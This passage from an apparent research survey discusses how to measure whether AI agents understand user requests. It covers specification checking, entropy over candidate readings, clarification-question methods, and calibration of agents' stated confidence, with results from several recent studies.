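Dai and colleagues studied how much an evaluator can check without asking the user. Having a model write the specification many times and accepting the most common version can fail, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. One task was to find the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications from a Qwen model, only five were right and eight had the same error of allowing −1 for every list, so the most common version was wrong.

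Their alternative makes the model express the same intent in two artificial languages, which they call "contrapuntal" after the musical technique of combining independent melodies:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary formal logic.
2. An algorithm cuts these into fragments and uses the fragments as the vocabulary of two new languages. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but none of the ten has the same structure in both.
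3. The model writes the specification again, ten times in each language.
4. A solver, which is a program that can prove logical statements, looks for pairs from different languages that mean exactly the same thing. The method accepts only specifications that belong to such a pair.

The model can't carry the structure of a mistake from one language to the other, so it should be less likely to make the same mistake twice.

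Dai and colleagues tested this on 161 short programming tasks from HumanEval+ and 175 harder ones from LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every known right output and caught every faulty program they tried. The "round trip" method in the table translates a specification into words and back, and accepts it if the two formal versions are equivalent. The correctness columns average results from three model settings.

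| Method | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common version | 52% | 73% | 43% | 49% |
| Round trip | 49% | 65% | 28% | 52% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 60% | 30% | 57% | 9% |

The contrapuntal method is the most accurate, but about four in ten of the specifications it accepts are still wrong. It also accepts nothing for most tasks. This is often reasonable, because the model's first ten attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. A result of "no agreement" is also useful because it can prompt an agent to ask the user a question before acting.

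Some of the improvement may come from being selective rather than from using two languages. The voting method accepts the most common version however few votes it gets, so a fairer comparison would require a large majority. The direct evidence that using two languages prevents repeated mistakes is modest. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same meaning 25% of the time if the model wrote both in ordinary logic and 22% of the time if they were in different contrapuntal languages. On LiveCodeBench, the corresponding rates were 10% and 6%.

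The method may be more useful for finding gaps. One HumanEval+ task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but its description doesn't define the result when the word to look for is empty. When the model wrote 22 valid specifications in ordinary logic, 13 returned "true" for this case and only two returned "false", so a vote would have hidden the problem. In one contrapuntal language, eight out of ten returned "false", and in the other all ten returned "true", which exposes a question that a user could settle in a few seconds.

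### Can anyone but the user judge a specification?

Lahiri argues that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. Dai and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method can reveal different readings but can't determine which one the user meant. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) uses a solver for much of the checking but still relies on some judgement that a formula captures what a sentence means.

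An audit of specifications written by experts, the obvious substitutes for the user, supports Lahiri. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines CLEVER, a benchmark that counts a model's specification as right only if it is proven equivalent to a human-written one. The audit found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all 80 findings. For another 13 tasks, the description allowed a valid reading that differed from the human-written specification.

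In 15 of the faulty specifications, the writer used "and" where the meaning required "if ... then". In the office example, this mistake would turn "if an invoice is unpaid, it is still in the folder" into "every invoice is unpaid and still in the folder", which is false if even one invoice has been paid.

Current models may write better specifications than those experts did. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid ones for up to 98.8% of the tasks, although that figure relies on the agent's own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. On the 80 tasks with sound references, two runs of the agent produced a valid specification for 77, but the agent could prove that its specification matched the reference for only 61. Anyone relying on the benchmark's score would therefore have underestimated how well the agent understood the tasks.

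Most users can't read formal logic. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests with people that formal rules about how a system behaves over time aren't inherently readable, and that experts overestimate how readable they are. *FlowCheck* (2026) restricts its rules to things a user can see in a web app, such as buttons and actions. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) avoids showing people formal text. For the question "How old is the youngest person", users look at a small database and choose between 19 and 23, and the software uses their choice to identify the right database query.

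So Lahiri is right about whose intent counts, but users can judge results much better than formulas. The office worker can look at a made-up folder of five invoices and say where each one should go. A computer can then check any number of specifications against that answer without taking more of the worker's time.

Automatic checks can also find some faults without the user, such as a specification that nothing can satisfy. This fault needs its own check because CLEVER's equivalence test treats any two impossible specifications as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found two cases in which an agent's specification passed that test this way.

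Automatic scores cannot detect a misreading that the specification and the tests share. If an agent misreads "old" as more than 90 days and writes both the rules and the expected results, the rules can accept every result the agent considers right and reject every altered one, but the agent will still archive the wrong invoices. The expected results therefore have to come from the worker, as held-out verdicts do.

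## Measuring how the agent's belief is spread over possible tasks

An agent may be undecided between several readings of a request, while a test or a formal rule captures only one. To measure how undecided the agent is, an evaluator can list the tasks the user might have meant, get the agent's probability for each, and repeat this after every exchange with the user.

In the invoice request, "old" could mean "from before this tax year" or "more than 90 days old", and "clear out" could mean "archive" or "delete", so the request has four possible readings. Suppose the agent asks about each term in turn.

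| Reading | Request only | After "archive them" | After "from before this tax year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive invoices from before this tax year | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Archive invoices over 90 days old | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Delete invoices from before this tax year | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete invoices over 90 days old | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.65 bits | 0.95 bits | 0 bits |

After each answer, the agent drops the readings that no longer fit and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Entropy turns each column into a single number:

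Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

For the first column, the entropy is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.65 bits. The maximum for four readings is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, reached when all four are equally likely. Dividing by the maximum gives a normalised entropy of 0.82, which can be compared across lists of different lengths.

Entropy doesn't depend on which reading has which probability. If the agent gave 0.5 to deleting everything over 90 days old and 0.05 to the reading the user wants, the entropy would still be 1.65 bits. An evaluator who knows the right reading should also record where the agent ranks it. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful readings is also useful. In the original example, the agent gives deletion a total probability of 0.2, which is a better reason to stop it than the entropy of 1.65 bits.

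The evaluator can estimate the probabilities by asking the agent the same question many times and counting its answers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so the evaluator can also label the readings A to D, ask for one letter, and look up the probability of each letter, though not every developer makes these probabilities available. The agent can also state its probabilities in words, but the evaluator needs to check them against results.

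### Fifteen candidate tasks

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* applies this method to 14 language models. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of making decisions when some relevant information is hidden. Here, the agent sees the conversation but not the task the user has in mind. The tasks come from three benchmarks: Shopping-MMLU (buying a product), GDPVal (professional work such as drafting a letter of intent for a property purchase) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work).

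1. The researchers take a fully specified task and add 14 similar ones. For shopping, these are other results from the same Amazon search. For the other benchmarks, a language model changes details such as the buyer or the price.
2. A language model rewrites the true task as an opening request at three levels of vagueness. For a toy excavator, the vaguest is "I need something to keep him busy".
3. The agent talks to a simulated user for up to 15 turns. Another model updates what this user has in mind after each exchange, so the user works out what they want gradually.
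4. After each turn, the agent ranks the 15 candidates in a separate conversation thread. The list never enters the main conversation, so it can't give the agent ideas for questions.
5. The run ends when the agent commits to a task. The main score is how often it ranks the true task first at that point.

The researchers checked whether a model could pick out the true task from the candidate lists alone for professional and command-line work. Without seeing any conversation, the model ranked the true task first 3.2% of the time for professional work and 6.9% for command-line work. Guessing would do so 6.7% of the time.

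| Average of 14 models | Vague request | Moderate | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
| Professional work | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Command-line work | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Newer models, or the same models with more reasoning, would probably do better.

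Concrete requests helped much less with shopping than with the other tasks, probably because they described what the buyer needed, and many products from one search would meet the same need. Qwen3.5-35B, the best model on vague shopping requests, fell from 53.9% to 41.7% as the requests became more concrete. More information shouldn't make an agent understand less, so the model's high score on vague requests may partly reflect something other than understanding.

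The agents were instructed to keep asking short questions until they were confident. But on vague requests, GPT-5.4 committed after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns, depending on the benchmark, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B took 6.4 to 8.5. The models that committed early on one benchmark also did so on the others. Longer conversations didn't guarantee better results, since Qwen3.5-9B ranked the right product first in only 15.8% of vague shopping tasks.

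### Being certain and being right

The researchers could calculate entropy for only five of the 14 models, because the others didn't provide letter probabilities. After each turn, they randomly reassigned the letters A to O to the 15 candidates, so that a preference for a particular letter couldn't build up over the conversation. They also asked the same question without the conversation and subtracted the resulting log-probabilities from those obtained with it.

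This correction removes any remaining preference for a letter, but it also removes sensible assumptions. Suppose an agent would give "archive" a probability of 0.8 without seeing any request, and still gives it 0.8 after a conversation that never mentions deletion. After the correction, "archive" and "delete" each have a probability of 0.5. The corrected number therefore reflects only what the agent learned from the conversation.

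Combining entropy with the ranking gives four possible outcomes when the agent commits.

| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Right task ranked first | Confidently right | Luckily right |
| Wrong task ranked first | Confidently wrong | Honestly uncertain |

An agent that is unsure whether the user meant "archive" or "delete" can still ask, but if it is wrongly confident that the user meant "delete", it has no reason to ask and will delete the files.

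On vague shopping requests, the largest Qwen model was confidently right in 21.1% of runs, versus 9.3% for the 9B model. It was also confidently wrong more often, in 43.0% of runs versus 36.3%. The pattern was the same for professional and command-line work, so the larger model's confidence was not a reliable sign that it had understood.

The researchers separate low from high entropy at the median of all runs, so about half of the runs count as confident even if every agent was almost certain or none was. A model's result also depends on which other models are compared with it. Qwen3.5-9B was confidently wrong in 36.3% of shopping runs in the main experiment, but in 53.0% in a separate comparison with trained versions of itself. The tasks weren't identical, but part of the difference probably comes from the change in the median. An evaluator can avoid this problem by fixing the cut-off in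 advance, for example at a normalised entropy of 0.2.

Training Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations reduced its false confidence more than it improved its accuracy. It was trained both by imitating good examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewarded a conversation if a separate model ranked the right product highly afterward.

| Vague shopping requests | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
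|---|---|---|---|
| Right product ranked first | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Confidently right | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Confidently wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Honestly uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| Fall in normalised entropy | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The untrained model had the largest fall in entropy but was right least often. A large fall in entropy therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned what the user wants, because the agent may be growing more certain of a mistake.

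### People asked better questions

Fifty people also played the assistant, each for one session on one of five products. They ranked the right product first in 48.0% of sessions, compared with 36.9% for GLM-5.1, the best model, and about 25% for the median model. These sessions began with concrete requests, so the 48% isn't comparable with the 22–32% for sessions that began with vague ones.

The lead over the best model could easily be chance, since the standard errors are 7.1 and 6.0 points. The results also depend heavily on which products were chosen. Half of the models were right every time about the dog treats, and 13 of the 14 were never right about the travel mug. On a combined score that rewards a high rank for the right product and subtracts a little for each turn, people came last, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.70 to 1.10 for the models. They may have taken little care in ranking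 products they had already rejected.

A follow-up experiment helps explain why people found the right product more often than the models did. The researchers gave the models transcripts of the human conversations and asked them to rank the products. The median model put the right one first 49.5% of the time, about twice as often as after its own conversations, and eight models beat the people who had asked the questions. The models could evidently interpret good answers, so their main problem was getting those answers. The result rests on the same five products, but the test is easy to copy. If an agent predicts the office worker's wishes well from a colleague's conversation with the worker but badly from its own, it needs to ask better questions.

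### How far understanding is separate from skill

All 14 models were about equally good at the shopping task when the researchers told them what the user was looking for, scoring between 81.1% and 88.4%. But when requests were vague, the right product's average position ranged widely across models, from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 is first place and 0 is last.

The models' skills differed more on professional and command-line work, where skill accounted for 43% and 50%, respectively, of the variation in how highly they ranked the right task. Another 39% on each benchmark was consistent variation that skill didn't explain. Models that were good at identifying the task on one benchmark also tended to be good at it on the others, even after adjusting for skill. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 models, five of them from the same family, but they support measuring understanding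 separately from skill.

All these scores also depend on the simulated user. To check the simulation, the researchers recruited 25 people for each of three assistants, had them ask for something they had previously bought on Amazon, and simulated users who wanted the same products. The assistants identified the right product for 40.9% of the real users and 42.0% of the simulated ones.

The averages are close, but GPT-5.4 was right for 50.0% of the real users and 36.5% of the simulated ones. With so few people, this difference could be noise. GPT-5.4 also took 10 to 12 turns in this check but committed within about two in the main experiment, so the conditions may have differed. The participants already knew what they wanted, so the check doesn't cover vague users, for whom the models scored lowest. When the researchers stopped updating the simulated user's intent during the conversation,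 all three assistants scored higher, which shows that the results depend on the simulator's design.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the answer

An agent that gives a different answer each time may not know what the user wants, or it may understand the request but not know the answer. Suppose the office worker asks how many old invoices there are, and the agent alternates between 140 and 150. If it is unsure what "old" means, a clarifying question will help. If it can't read the dates on some scanned invoices, its answers will still vary even if the worker explains exactly what "old" means. Researchers call uncertainty from an ambiguous request *aleatoric* and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge *epistemic*.

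Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, introduced a method called Intent-Sim, which measures doubt about the request by simulating the user's replies:

1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. It then plays the user and answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model compares every pair of answers and links two answers if either one implies the other. Answers that are linked, directly or through others, form a group.
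4. The share of answers in each group becomes its probability, and the entropy of these probabilities is the score.

One example is translating "There, on the trunk" into French. The model generates a question about what kind of trunk the user means. In 60% of the simulated replies, the trunk is the back of a car, and in 40% it is a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the replies refer to awards she won and 20% to nominations, which gives 0.72 bits.

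The grouping rule can hide an important gap. Suppose the simulated replies about the invoices are "move them to the archive", "delete them" and "get them out of the folder". Archiving and deleting both imply getting the files out of the folder, so the method could put all three replies in one group and report an entropy of zero. Grouping two replies only when each implies the other would prevent this. The score also covers only the gap that the model's one question addresses. If the agent asks which folder the worker means, the score won't show whether it is unsure about deletion.

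Zhang and Choi tested how well Intent-Sim identified requests where clarification would improve the result. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request that would benefit from clarification gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that wouldn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Intent-Sim's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.63 across six combinations of model and task, and it was the best of four methods in four of the six combinations. When the models could ask about only 10% of the requests, using Intent-Sim to choose them achieved between 6% and 24% of the improvement from asking about every request. Choosing at random would achieve 10%. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are now very old.

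Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, first released in 2023, separate the two kinds of doubt explicitly. One model writes several clarified versions of the request, and another answers each version ten times. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

Entropy of all the answers = disagreement between the clarified versions + average entropy within each version

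In symbols, where X is the request, C a clarification and Y the answer:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

The first term on the right, called mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the clarification. It is the expected gain used earlier to choose invoices on which the readings disagree. Two equally likely versions of the invoice question show how the split works.

| Problem | Answers if "old" means before this tax year | Answers if "old" means over 90 days | Total | Disagreement between versions | Average within each version |
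|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Always 140 | Always 150 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unreadable dates | 140 or 150, equally often | 140 or 150, equally often | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The total is the same in both rows, so measuring only the total wouldn't show whether to ask the user or improve the date reader. But the accuracy of the split depends on the clarifications. If every clarified version still leaves "old" undefined, the doubt about its meaning ends up in the last column and looks like a lack of knowledge.

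### Asking several models

Both methods can rely on a single model, which may give the same answer every time because it misses other readings of the request. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead uses disagreement between different models. Five models each answer the request once, software groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy across the groups measures how unclear the request is.

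If four models agree and one doesn't, the entropy is 0.50 using natural logarithms, or 0.72 bits. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for asking a question lower, at 0.45, so one disagreeing model is enough to flag a request.

| Benchmark | Requests that need clarification | Flagged by sampling one model repeatedly | Flagged by comparing five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 53.9% | 77.8% |
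| IN3 | 88.0% | 34.3% | 73.2% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 31.0% | 61.1% |

Using repeated answers from one model flags too few requests on every benchmark. Comparing models comes much closer to the right number on IN3, a benchmark of vague tasks for agents, but flags too many on the other two. The table gives only overall rates, so it doesn't show whether either method flags the right requests.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree on an answer even when essential information is missing, so they have another model judge directly whether the request is complete. When this judgement conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides between them. The two conflicted in 52% of the training examples, so entropy alone decides far fewer cases than the simple threshold suggests.

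The researchers used the resulting decisions to train a small model that decides whether to ask. It was right on 81.9% of ClariLM-test and 65.2% of CLAMBER, compared with 61.9% and 50.0% for always asking. On IN3 it was right on 87.0%, slightly less than the 88.0% for always asking.

Disagreement between models shows that a request is unclear, but it doesn't show what a particular agent believes. Models might split evenly between archiving and deleting the invoices while the agent about to do the job is certain it should delete them. The evaluator can use the disagreement to find readings worth listing, but still has to obtain the agent's own probabilities for them.

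### When the right task isn't on the list

In the opening example, the agent's entropy fell to zero after two answers from the user. The agent would still archive unpaid invoices and the folder of the client in dispute, because none of the four readings mentioned either exception. Entropy measures only how the agent divides its belief among the listed tasks. If the true task isn't on the list, low entropy means the agent is certain of a wrong one.

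*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* avoids this problem by always including the true task among the 15 candidates. This makes the scores easy to interpret, but the test is easier than real work. An agent that has not considered disputes might still recognise "leave the disputed client's folder alone" as plausible when it appears on a list.

A measure of ambiguity can be less accurate when its list of possible clarifications is incomplete. Hou and colleagues tested whether their method could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones in AmbigQA, a set of factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.72 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 0.90 with those supplied by the dataset. On a set of ambiguous instructions, using the dataset's clarifications raised the score from 0.81 to 0.97. The improvement came from the list of clarifications, since the calculation was the same each time.

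A model can also miss a reading because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films can be completely certain of its answer, although the question is still ambiguous. Even the strongest model they tested could reach clearly fewer valid answers, on average, than the questions allowed.

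CircleClar is based on the view that a model should ask for clarification only if it can reach at least two valid answers itself. By that standard, most of the earlier methods tested, including Intent-Sim and clarification ensembling, detected ambiguity little better than guessing. CircleClar has the model list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and answer those questions several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. This removes many invented alternatives, but it can't add a reading missing from the first list.

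Their standard makes sense for factual questions, where a model that knows only one film can't answer questions about the other. It fits an agent with access to files less well, because the office worker's dispute matters most when the agent doesn't know about it. An evaluator therefore needs to count the readings of the request that the agent can't come up with as well as those it can.

Training can make the lists more complete. In *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to write up to five interpretations of a question, each with its own answer. In one database example, "the required experience for the best-paid role" could mean the minimum number of years, the preferred number, or both. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers when a question was ambiguous, and for not adding spurious ones when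 the question was clear. The training data needed only the valid answers, so nobody had to write out the interpretations.

| Ambiguous questions | All valid answers found |
|---|---|
| Databases (Ambrosia) | 74.1% |
| Conversations about a text (Abg-CoQA) | 61.0% |
| Databases from a benchmark not used in training (AmbiQT) | 49.1% |

The model still missed at least one valid answer for about a quarter of the questions on its best benchmark and half the questions on the unfamiliar benchmark. It also listed too many interpretations of clear questions, and only 40.7% of its answers to the clear conversational questions matched the correct one. For an evaluator collecting candidate interpretations, extra ones are a smaller problem than missing ones, because a person can delete a silly interpretation in seconds but may never notice an omission.

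These benchmarks also count only the readings that their annotators recorded, and no annotator could list an exception as local as this office's dispute.

Adding "none of these" to the list can help if the agent suspects that something is missing. But an agent that has never considered a dispute has no reason to choose "none of these", so a low probability for that option is weak evidence that the list is complete. The user's verdicts on held-out invoices are a better check because they don't depend on the list.

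## Checking whether stated confidence matches results

An agent can also state in words its probability of success, and an evaluator can compare these probabilities with the agent's results over many tasks.

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent reports 80% confidence on many requests, it should get about 80% of them right. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates the requests the agent has understood from those it has not. An agent can have one without the other. For example, an agent that gets half of its requests right and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help decide when to ask the user a question, because the score is the same whether the agent has understood the request or misread it.

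### Scoring stated probabilities

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on each of ten tasks and gets five right. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong answer adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.34. Always saying "50%" scores 0.25 whatever the results. Unlike the score in the GATE study, this one doesn't reward exaggeration. If something is true 70% of the time, saying "70%" averages 0.21 and saying "100%" averages 0.30.

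*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only calibration. The evaluator sorts the tasks into bands by stated probability, such as 80–89%, and for each band finds the gap between the average stated probability and the share of tasks the agent got right.

ECE = Σ (tasks in the band ÷ all tasks) × |average stated probability − share right|

The ten tasks above are all in one band, so the ECE is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.30, a gap of 30 points.

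AUROC, used earlier to score methods for flagging unclear requests, measures discrimination. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an agent stated 90% and 60% for two tasks it got right, and 70% and 60% for two it got wrong. The success has the higher number in two of the four possible success-failure pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 2.5/4 = 0.625.

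The table compares four agents that each get five out of ten tasks right.

| What the agent says | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% every time | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 90% when right, 70% when wrong | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 90% when right, 10% when wrong | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |

The agent that says 90% or 70% has the worst ECE, but an evaluator could use it immediately by having it ask a question whenever it says 70%. It has the same Brier score as the agent that always says 50%. It therefore makes sense to report AUROC alongside ECE or the Brier score.

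A low Brier score can also be misleading when success is rare. If an agent succeeds with probability p and always states p as its confidence, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is p × (1 − p). For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the Brier score is 0.09, which looks excellent but requires no ability to tell which tasks are more likely to succeed.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

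Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, one agent tried to repair the software, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the repair began, the second agent could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the repair, it saw the first agent's work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished repair, either with a neutral prompt or with instructions to look for bugs first.

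| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

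Every prediction was far too high. The best Brier score in the table's conditions was 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

The estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than the neutral reviews for all three models, although the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the reviewer's confidence. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the name of a browser setting. After seeing the repair, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because even the best results are barely distinguishable from guessing. The 95% intervals for the estimates made beforehand run from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude.

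Confidence usually fell during the work, but the drop did not help identify failures. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

### Lower numbers or better information

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models. The reviewer might find real faults and lower its estimates mainly for the bad repairs, or it might lower its estimates for all repairs, which also improves calibration when most repairs fail.

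Kaddour and colleagues separated these by comparing how far the estimates fell on successes and on failures.

| Average fall after looking for bugs | Successful repairs | Failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount either way, so the bug hunt added no information. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to convert an agent's stated probabilities into realistic ones, reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The ordinary reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected numbers were probably all close to 35%. An evaluator can use recalibration to correct the level of an agent's confidence, but not to identify which tasks will fail.

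Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed repairs than on successful ones, which suggests that the reviewers found real faults. In one case, a neutral reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line repair that later failed, while the bug hunter gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. With 100 tasks, though, neither model's difference was statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

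The same test works for any prompt meant to make an agent more careful. An evaluator might tell the invoice agent to list everything the office worker could disagree with before stating its confidence. If the agent's confidence then drops by the same amount whether it understood or misread the request, the evaluator could have got the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score.

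Agreement between several models is also weak evidence that they have read a request correctly. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. They agreed largely because they all expected success. After the reviewers had looked for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

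### Predicting success in advance

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". All the models were overconfident, though most could tell the problems they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. Larger and newer models weren't generally better at making this distinction, except within the Claude family.

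A second experiment tested whether experience helps. Each model received nine job offers in a row, which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them, and told it the result of every job it accepted. All the models still predicted success more than half the time on average. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more jobs, which raised their profits, but most of the gain came from greater caution and little from better judgement about which jobs to accept.

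The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated probabilities, so those probabilities seem to guide the decisions. An overconfident agent will therefore tend to go ahead when it should stop. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise solve the problem before predicting whether it would succeed. Agents that reason first may behave differently.

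In the third experiment, models with and without reasoning repaired software and updated their estimates after every action. Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Claude's estimates fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. This may be because the working agent judged itself in one study and a separate agent judged it in the other. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that confidence averaged 77% halfway through long tasks, when only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed. Average confidence was 65% at the end. An evaluator shouldn't assume that confidence will become accurate as the work proceeds, or that a rise or fall is meaningful without checking this for the agent being evaluated.

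### Results from 2026 models

More recent models are still overconfident, by widely varying amounts. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on the other. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none, so one model's calibration is a poor guide to another's.

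In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on much harder material. In August 2026 the model listed 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After the researchers removed 13 unsuitable ones, its average estimate for the remaining 87 was 62%. It resolved nine of them, or 10%, with computer-checked proofs.

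The model's Brier score was 0.35, worse than always saying 50%, but its AUROC was 0.71. Among the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, it resolved four (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could use these ratings to decide which conjectures to try first, but shouldn't treat them as accurate probabilities. The model is probably less overconfident in general than in this test, because choosing problems with high estimates selects many that it overestimated. Neither study includes the flagship models released since September 2026, which may be better calibrated.

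### Taking task difficulty out of the score

A fairly high AUROC may mean only that an agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose an agent attempts an easy request and a hard request four times each. It reports 90% confidence on every attempt at the easy request and succeeds three times. It reports 30% on every attempt at the hard request and succeeds once. Its AUROC over all eight attempts is 0.75. But comparing only attempts at the same request gives 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

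Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, calculates AUROC in four ways:

- *Pooled* AUROC compares steps from any successful attempt with steps from any failed one.
- *Between-task* AUROC uses each task's average confidence, so it measures whether the agent recognises hard tasks.
- *Within-task* AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes difficulty.
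- *Depth-matched* AUROC also requires the two attempts to have reached the same step.

The last comparison matters because failed attempts often run longer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, combined the confidence stated at each step into one score for the whole attempt, and reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Dividing 1 by the number of steps did better, at 0.96 to 0.99, so the confidence score's high AUROC mostly reflected the length of the attempts.

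Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of eventual success at every step. The model attempted each ALFWorld task several times, and training rewarded it for succeeding and for a low squared error between its stated confidence and the final result.

| ALFWorld | Untrained | Trained, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
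| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

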